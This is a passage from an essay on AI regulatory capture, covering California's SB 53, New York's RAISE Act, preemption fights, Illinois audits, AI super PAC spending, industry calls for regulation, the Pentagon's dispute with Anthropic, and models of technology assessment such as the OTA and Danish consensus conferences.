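Newsom's stated reasons do not explain everything that happened to SB 53. A July 2025 draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. City & State New York (2025) reported that the bill became law after significant changes "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". So the companies very probably influenced both bills. To prove capture, a critic would also have to show that this left the public worse off. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree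 about whether a ban on risky releases or a duty to publish would protect the public better at this stage.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Trade associations such as NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied against it. After it passed, they pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

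In December, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the bill's entire text. The replacement was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). City & State New York reports that she treated this as her best offer and that legislators refused to weaken the bill that much. They eventually won back some of what she had cut. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

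| | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
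| Maximum penalty | $10 million, and $30 million for later violations | $1 million, and $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's fifteen days, and gained the new office, but they lost the ban on risky releases, and the maximum fine was cut by 90%.

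Hochul gave her own explanation in the memorandum she issued with her signature, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a model whose abilities nobody fully understands. Matching California's law also spares developers from preparing two sets of documents on the same dangers. Hochul rewrites many bills this way, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found that she had used such "chapter amendments" more than any of her predecessors.

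The lobbying could still be a cause of the changes. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes them to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The order of events supports her explanation, since the industry failed to persuade the legislature, then turned to one official who could block the bill, and got a weaker law.

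This case comes closer than the others to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The legislature's bill is a reasonable starting point for judging the public interest, because elected politicians had heard the industry's objections and passed it anyway. Policy then moved towards the industry's position, and the industry had worked for that. But voters elected Hochul too, and the companies had asked her to reject the bill, not to copy California's law. Evidence about why she acted is missing. Her office's correspondence from that autumn might show whether she was planning the rewrite before the lobbyists called, or whether any company suggested the text.

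Capture is also supposed to be consistent or repeated. The California and New York legislatures both passed bans on risky releases. Newsom vetoed California's ban, and the March 2026 amendments removed New York's. That is the beginning of a pattern, but two cases are very few, and they are not really independent because New York took its replacement text from California.

### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

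A company that dislikes state laws can also ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed in a March submission to the White House that companies voluntarily working with the federal government get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Google also asked the White House to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on developing frontier AI, TechTarget reported.

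By June 2025, Republican leaders had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax bill. The ban was a top priority for Meta and for Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Many companies left the lobbying to trade associations. Microsoft's vice president for government affairs warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

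The argument for federal preemption has some merit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A developer sells the same model everywhere and cannot easily train a different one for each state. CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how fast people adopt AI.

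Opponents of the ban included officials from all 50 states. The Markup (2025) lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, which seldom campaign together. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) also lists a majority of Republican governors and a group of parents whose children had died from online harms. Senators first softened the ban by applying it only to states that wanted certain federal subsidies. Ted Cruz, who led the effort, then offered to halve the ban to five years and exempt laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

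The vote is some of the best evidence against the view that the industry controls Congress, though it exaggerates how badly the industry lost. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had not abandoned it the night before, and he voted to remove the ban once it was doomed. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* described this second defeat as possibly an even bigger blow than the first.

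After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump did what he could by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December 2025, starts from the premise that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some broadband money to the states that had them. Trump's proposals for a federal law would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

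The order gave the industry much of what it had lobbied for, but Trump may not have needed persuading. He had revoked his predecessor's AI policy in January 2025, two months before OpenAI's letter. He has limited power to override a state law by himself, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". In late April 2026, more than six weeks after its deadline, the Commerce Department had not published its list, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

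The order may have had more effect in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order singled out. xAI sued to block the law, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the suit. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

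This resembles the models of coercive pressure in Dal Bó's review. Akerman, a law firm, attributes the repeal to political pressure and xAI's lawsuit. But Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The suit also raised a real constitutional question. If the law violated the Constitution, repealing it was right, but because Colorado gave in early, no judge will decide whether it did. The case shows influence and possibly more, since a state dropped duties it had chosen to impose while under threat from a company and the federal government together.

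The industry also lost in Connecticut, where CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont in May 2026 to veto a broad AI law and he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's when the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

The demand that Congress block state AI laws has shrunk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have preempted state laws for three years, less than a third as long as the original ban. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers, but only in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)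 from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

In return, the bill would require large developers to undergo an annual audit, and the very largest to let a licensed outside body assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risks far enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent danger, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. No state law yet goes this far. A federal override can therefore leave people with more protection than before, so we need to look at what replaces the state rules before treating preemption as proof of capture.

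On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a further change that would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep any law that protects people better. This would give the industry very little of the uniformity it wanted. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws yet, and the question passes in January to a House with a Democratic majority.

### Illinois and the audits

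Illinois enacted the audit requirement that legislators had removed from SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Most of it follows the laws of California and New York, but developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the country. New York had passed a similar rule but later dropped it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

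Companies changed what they wanted from Illinois over a few months. In April OpenAI was backing a different bill, SB 3444. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and preferred a bill that would also have made developers liable for serious harm to children. The liability shield did not pass. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

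OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, while the trade associations NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it. NetChoice (2026) told legislators that the bill's audits were impossible because no recognized standards or certified auditors existed, yet companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. Much the same argument had helped to secure a delay in Brussels, but in Illinois it led only to clarifications. Capitol Wolf reported that legislators specified who may carry out an audit and what it should include, and added protection for companies' confidential information.

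The bill's supporters could just as easily have proposed the clarifications. A Republican senator, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, and fixing that made the law stronger. The trade associations failed to remove the requirement they objected to most, which is evidence against capture.

But the endorsements make the law less of a defeat for the leading developers. The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own published framework, so a company that promises little is unlikely to fail. New York City's bias audits have a similar weakness. The law also leaves out child protection, which some Illinois legislators wanted to include. A House bill described by Capitol News Illinois would have required companies to report incidents involving children and to have a protection plan for chatbots that minors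 are likely to use.

The two chambers had worked on AI largely separately, and Anthropic had backed a bill that covered child safety, so that omission doesn't show that the companies kept it out. The endorsements don't show that the audits are harmless either, because an auditor with access to a company's records could find that it had ignored its own safety plan, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty. Nobody will know how often that happens, or whether companies respond by promising less, until the first audits in 2028.

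## If AI companies disagree and ask to be regulated, can they still capture the debate?

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same audit law in Illinois, but people connected with the two companies funded opposing sides in congressional elections for much of 2026. Such disagreement is an obvious objection to the capture account. If AI companies want different laws, no law can satisfy all of them, and each has a reason to expose the others' self-serving arguments. Some have even asked Congress to regulate them, which would be an odd request if the industry controlled its regulators.

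The objection does refute the idea that a united industry dictates the law. But one faction could still capture policy at the expense of another, or the factions could argue fiercely over a few questions and not discuss the rest.

### Two networks of donors

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Public First, which followed some months later to counter it.

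| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
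| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), together with an allied group; she lost | |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), who won | $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican), who lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican), who lost | |
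| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), who won |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it went to elections. So one can't simply count those gifts as campaign spending.

The two networks' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. His June primary drew more than $40 million of outside money, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but he came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) had reported that one purpose of the spending was to punish lawmakers who push state AI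 rules. Bores's defeat may have been enough for that purpose, since a legislator in another state may well have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill can end a career.

After the primary, the networks became much more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most its side spent on a competitive race was in support of Graham in South Carolina. She lost by more than four points to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

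### What did the money buy?

The results are poor evidence of how voters judged either network's position on regulation. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress. In Florida's 25th District, the light-regulation camp's candidate beat the safety camp's, but the winner was also the Democrat. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living and government corruption.

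The writer Molly White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, in the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, super PACs for AI and cryptocurrency had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of that was crypto money. Fairshake, the main crypto network, lost three races on which the crypto industry had spent $58.6 million.

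A donor can also keep its influence when its candidates lose. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that crypto groups spread small sums over races their candidates were going to win anyway, which rewards loyalty and improves the groups' record. Much of their power in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of them. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats may serve a similar purpose, and the group still had just over $20 million after the election. But lawmakers presumably fear a network less after it publicly loses its most expensive fights. A better measure of influence than election results would compare the AI votes of members of the new Congress who received money with those of similar members who received none.

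Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes the strongest case that the industry can capture the debate. The centre, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, found that AI developers and key individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. This total is much higher than the $79 million that super PACs spent on congressional races because it counts donations to the groups rather than spending by them. The centre treats the donors as a single interest, "Big AI", whose money drowns out ordinary people. It also notes that AI companies and executives gave millions to Donald Trump's inauguration, and argues that they got clear policy benefits in return.

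Trump may have wanted those policies anyway, and the same may be true of his order against state AI laws. Adding the gifts together is also misleading because the two sides were trying to defeat each other, with some donors paying to elect Bores and others paying to stop him.

The centre mentions a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Five weeks after the centre published its study, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so on this question, at least, the industry's money had not kept opponents from being heard.

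### Do the companies set the limits of the argument?

Rivalry between AI companies might only limit the debate to two industry positions. Suppose two airlines argue over whether an airport should close at eleven or at midnight, and each hires lawyers, buys advertisements and backs its own candidate for mayor. The airlines' disagreement is sincere, but nobody in the debate discusses whether the town needs an airport at all, which is the question some residents care about.

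Some of what the two camps want fits this description. Leading the Future wants federal law to override state laws on AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, also accepts a federal override but calls for a "surgical" one that leaves states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and anything else the federal law doesn't cover. The disagreement over how much to override is important, but both positions assume that private companies will go on building frontier models, and neither network campaigned on who should own them.

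Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a similar division among people who worry about AI safety. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing their models' capabilities, while others would rather keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The second strategy would suit any company that considers itself responsible.

Other evidence doesn't fit the theory of two industry positions, which describes the large donors better than the public. The data centre votes were about whether to build the centres at all, and opposition to them didn't follow the companies' split over safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to create a cabinet-level agency for AI, which goes well beyond anything Leading the Future would accept. A committee called Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who want to regulate both AI and data centres, won all six races it entered.

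To find out whether the donors narrowed the debate in Congress, researchers could take subjects that neither network campaigned on, such as ownership or working conditions, and record how often candidates raised them before and after receiving money. If candidates backed by both networks raised these subjects less often afterward, while similar candidates without such backing did not, the money probably narrowed the debate. If candidates kept raising them, or if the networks supported people who went further than their donors, that would look like real competition between views. The witness lists for the new Congress's hearings will offer another test. If all the witnesses came from the two camps, the hearing would be narrow even if they disagreed about audits.

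### What did the companies ask for in September 2026?

On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

The columnist Erick Erickson quotes the main requests in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down together. To show that they were doing so, they would let outside evaluators work on their premises with the same equipment and building access as staff. He suggested METR, an organization that tests AI models. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. Amodei also asked Congress to require transparency and third-party audits, and wrote that for antitrust reasons it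 would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions" between the companies.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because that would raise prices for their customers. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could break that law even if the companies signed it only for safety, and outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a cartel.

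David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also suggest how safety talks could work. In the sentence Erickson quotes, Amodei asks for less than an exemption. Whether Congress chose to have the government mediate the talks or merely "enable" them would matter a great deal, because a government that mediates could refuse a bad agreement, while one that only enables the talks might not be present.

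These requests extended earlier ones. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to publish safety frameworks, test results and regular risk reports, and to hire independent evaluators. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal law, with evaluations for severe risks, similar transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government procurement. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the obligations listed in the blueprint have to be met in sequence, but that the blueprint does not state their prerequisites. A company can safely endorse a duty that cannot take effect until someone else has completed earlier work.

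### Could the companies mean it?

Amodei's stated reason is that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom and make serious harm more likely. This is a good argument for a law, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to a less careful rival and the world is no safer. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would therefore want a rule that bound everyone. In June, Amodei added in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that on 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation and warned that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

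But a company that wanted only to protect its position might ask for the same law. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

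We can't tell from the request alone which explanation is right, and both may be. The request would be more convincing if it came from a company that was behind its competitors, or if it included something against the company's own interests. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it urged California not to legislate too prescriptively, but two years later it wanted mandatory independent evaluation. In the meantime, the models had become much more dangerous, but Anthropic had also become a market leader. However, it opposed the Illinois liability shield, which would have protected Anthropic too.

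### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $5 million a year for a safety audit. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $25 million would spend a fifth and might close. If the start-up would otherwise have taken $50 million a year of the large developer's profits, its closure would leave the large developer $45 million a year better off after paying for the audit.

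The audit could still be worthwhile even if the large developer profits from it, because it might prevent an accident that would cost far more than any lost competition. Legislators can also remove most of the developer's advantage by applying the duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold used in California and New York. The start-up then pays nothing, and a company with revenue of $600 million pays less than 1 per cent of it.

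Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, reports that Anthropic points to these thresholds as proof that it tries to spare smaller companies, but that start-ups dispute whether the thresholds free them from extra costs. An exempt start-up might, for example, still have to answer a large customer's questions about compliance with the law. Surveys of what exempt companies spend would help settle this.

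Erickson makes the same argument about fixed costs, but his main example of a threatened competitor is Meta, whose openly available models he says trail the best closed ones by about four months. Meta spent almost $6 million on lobbying in a single quarter, so it can afford an audit. A ban on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would hurt Meta far more. Erickson's argument would apply to such a ban, or to an approval process that only the largest companies could get through, but not to audits in general.

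The columnist Timothy Carney thinks the word "capture" is misleading here. *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (Carney, 2026) rejected the assumption that big business always wants the government to leave it alone. A week later, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued that an industry has no need to capture regulations it created and already controls.

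This is a useful correction to the image of an honest agency that companies slowly corrupt, and Stigler would have agreed. It also fits the Illinois audits, which check a company against its own safety framework. But Carney's metaphor fits the main American laws less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the predecessor of California's current law, and Leading the Future spent over $8 million against a man who had helped write New York's law. Legislators initiated both laws, though companies later weakened them, or probably did.

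Even when an industry does bring about a rule, the result is "regulatory robbery", the term in Carney's headline, only if someone has lost something.

### Capture as an accusation

According to Erickson's column in The Alpena News, Sacks told the companies that he would treat any demand for rules they had designed as another attempt at capture. The conservative commentator Mollie Hemingway went further, saying that supporters of AI regulation wanted control after Trump leaves office so that they could censor people and "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance, 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*).

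Used like this, the charge can defeat any proposal, because a company can be accused of protecting its profits if it opposes a rule and of shutting out competitors if it supports one. The accusation also benefits the donors to Leading the Future, who want light regulation, by making a rival's request for stricter rules look like a trick.

Erickson's column shows how suspicion can exceed the evidence. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that drew 165 million views that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Erickson points out that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund connected with an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also received a scholarship in 2022 from another investor's foundation. None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic wanted him to resign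 or told him what to write. Erickson himself mentions a report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to people buying its shares, so it would be odd for the company to encourage that backlash.

Sacks's complaint about METR is more serious. He alleged that it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and an auditor with close ties to the company it audits is a problem. Congress could solve this by letting a public body choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers. It could also exempt small companies and leave developers fully liable for the harm they cause. Full liability would meet Erickson's objection that Amodei's essay doesn't mention liability.

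A person who mainly fears capture should much prefer this version. If they reject it just as firmly and still call it capture, they probably object to regulation itself. That can be a respectable position, but defending it requires arguments about the benefits and drawbacks of rules rather than about who asked for them.

Many people who make the charge pass this test. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf also objects to the industry policing itself, and says regulation can change what companies find profitable. For these critics, the danger of capture is a reason to have public officials write the rules. The charge is well founded when a critic can point to a provision that helps the company more than it helps the public, and explain what should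 replace it.

The companies that asked for rules have so far received little from Washington. Terry (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. If the September requests were an attempt at capture, they had not yet succeeded.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Trump administration went beyond ignoring Anthropic when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger government systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

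Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

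A government that Anthropic had captured would not have done this. But the case is much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because a government can punish one company while favouring its competitors, who may pick up the lost contracts. OpenAI has been moving towards military work, and Fortune reported in November that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he resigned. That is not evidence that OpenAI was involved in the designation. Calling the case capture by rivals would require showing that they worked to bring about the designation, and the quarrel over restrictions explains it well enough without them.

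The Pentagon is independent of Anthropic, but it isn't a neutral judge of the public interest either, because it is a customer that wants as much freedom as possible to use what it buys. Its role doesn't fit the definition of capture, which concerns a regulated industry, but it has a large stake in which dangers the government takes seriously. Beck's relations of definition describe this case better. Anthropic had raised the dangers of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government defined the danger as a supplier that might interfere with its own product, and that was the danger the appeals court considered.

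The government has a good democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not Anthropic's chief executive, and an officer has reason to worry about software that its maker might change during a war. But this argument supports letting elected politicians decide, and Congress did not decide whether the military should use AI in these two ways. The question arose in a disagreement between the Pentagon and its supplier, and the Americans the surveillance might cover had no part in it. Congress could still legislate on both uses, and the law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

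## What makes a public debate about technology more reflective?

Beck begins his answer in *Risk Society* with in vitro fertilization, which doctors introduced while expert commissions around the world were still writing reports on its possible effects. Over 600 children had already been born through it by early 1984. Legislators could hardly have judged the social effects beforehand, because nobody could study them until the children existed. Beck thinks doctors can act before society has debated the consequences because their profession controls its own research, training and hospitals. A discovery can therefore go from the laboratory to the patient without anyone else's consent.

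Beck discusses proposals to make parliaments decide earlier about new technology, including "modernization parliaments" in which experts from several fields would approve or reject plans. He shares the aim but thinks the proposals wrongly assume that modern society has a control centre, and he expects them mainly to create bureaucratic obstacles.

He has similar doubts about an ecological welfare state, which would insure people against illness from pollution much as pensions insure them against old age. Its advocates would also change the law so that sick people no longer had to prove what caused their illness. That change could work without the rest of the scheme. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant after software scores her CV. To prove that the software was unfair, she would need records that only the employer and the vendor have. If they had to prove that it was fair instead,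 they would have to produce those records or lose the case.

Shifting the burden of proof to companies would help people whose evidence never meets the official standard, like the farm workers in the herbicide dispute. But a company that funds every study of its product can choose which studies to run. A costly standard may even suit a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to meet it. So someone other than the company should set the standard and preferably choose the researchers.

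Beck proposes protecting critics wherever people make decisions about technology. He writes that strong, independent courts and media are essential, but that past experience shows they are not enough. He wants people to fight for a right to criticism within professions and organizations, as they once fought for the right to strike. Engineers could then report the risks they see at work, many of which outsiders can't recognize. The four Meta employees who gave Congress internal documents about risks to children did roughly what he had in mind.

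This would weaken companies' hold on information, and it costs very little. But a company could appoint a team of internal critics, publish their milder findings and ignore the rest. Engineers also usually know more about how a system might fail than about whether a town needs it. Beck's hopes for sub-politics from below are more useful for that question. He saw citizens' groups and protest movements as "forms of experimental democracy". In 2009 he added that people who are the "living side effects" of other people's decisions should have a say in them, even across borders. He admitted that this would require a radical reconstruction of national and international law.

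### An office that worked for Congress

Beck left the practical details open, but the United States had already tried one way to inform legislators before they made decisions. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service, such complaints led Congress to create its own source of advice in 1972.

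The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. Committee chairs, the board and the director could each request a study. In 23 years the office published about 750 reports and papers. It set out options without recommending any. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

The law required the OTA to identify other ways of carrying out a programme and other programmes "for achieving requisite goals". Its mandate therefore covered alternatives but not the goals themselves, which is only half of what Beck meant by reflection. Its studies could still challenge a whole project. Representative Rush Holt later recalled that when the OTA examined President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles, it found that the technology would not work as claimed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised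 the office's independence in general but accused it of political bias in this case.

Critics also complained that the OTA was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had decided. In 1995, after the Republicans had won both houses, Congress stopped funding the office. The main argument for the cut was that other agencies did the same work. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, suggests that the office's neutrality made it hard to defend, because it looked much like any other research service.

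We know fairly little about how the Office of Technology Assessment affected decisions. The Research Service reports that the office's assessments helped to shape laws on energy, health care and other subjects, but The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* found that its reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. The office refused to make recommendations, so its work would rarely be traceable in the text of a law, and its influence may have been greater than anyone can now show.

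The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Reviving the OTA would be easy, because Congress closed it without repealing the 1972 law that created it. The House voted $6 million to revive it in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

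An office like this makes legislators less dependent on experts who have a stake in the answer. An industry could still capture the office by persuading committee chairs not to request a study, or the people who control its budget that it is biased.

### Letting citizens question the experts

Denmark's Board of Technology, which had close ties to the Danish parliament, let ordinary people ask the questions that OTA studies left to politicians and specialists. Blok (2007) describes the Board's "consensus conferences" in *Experts on public trial*. The organizers put together a panel of 14 to 16 citizens from different backgrounds. After reading an introduction to the subject, the citizens wrote their own questions and picked experts from a list. The experts answered in public, and the panel then wrote a joint statement. In Montreal, by contrast, experts wrote both the preliminary declaration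 and the recommendations.

After an early conference on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. In 1989, after a conference on food irradiation, it adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices. Parliament might have decided the same without the conferences, but these are better results than most consultations have. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He concluded that such conferences help elected politicians to assess technology but can't replace them, and are more likely to be effective in a country with a strong and articulate civil society.

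Blok studied a less successful conference from May 2003, on whether environmental policy should rely on economics. The Danish government had promised "more environment for money" and already favoured cost-benefit analysis. Economists disagreed in front of the panel about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one and can decide the outcome of an analysis. Damage of 1 million kroner in fifty years counts as about 228,000 kroner today at a rate of 3 per cent, but only 54,000 at 6 per cent. An environmental sociologist suggested a rate of zero, at which it would count in full. Blok thinks this forced the economists to reveal how much they disagreed about what had looked like a technical matter.

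The panel accepted environmental economics as a useful tool on certain conditions, for example that ethical judgements not be left to economists and that every analysis state its uncertainties. Blok attributes this "yes, but" response partly to the organizers, whose introductory material assumed that the method would become more influential, so rejecting it would have seemed unrealistic. The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the panel's statement, probably because the parties had already taken sides. The project's coordinator called this lack of interest disappointing and unusual.

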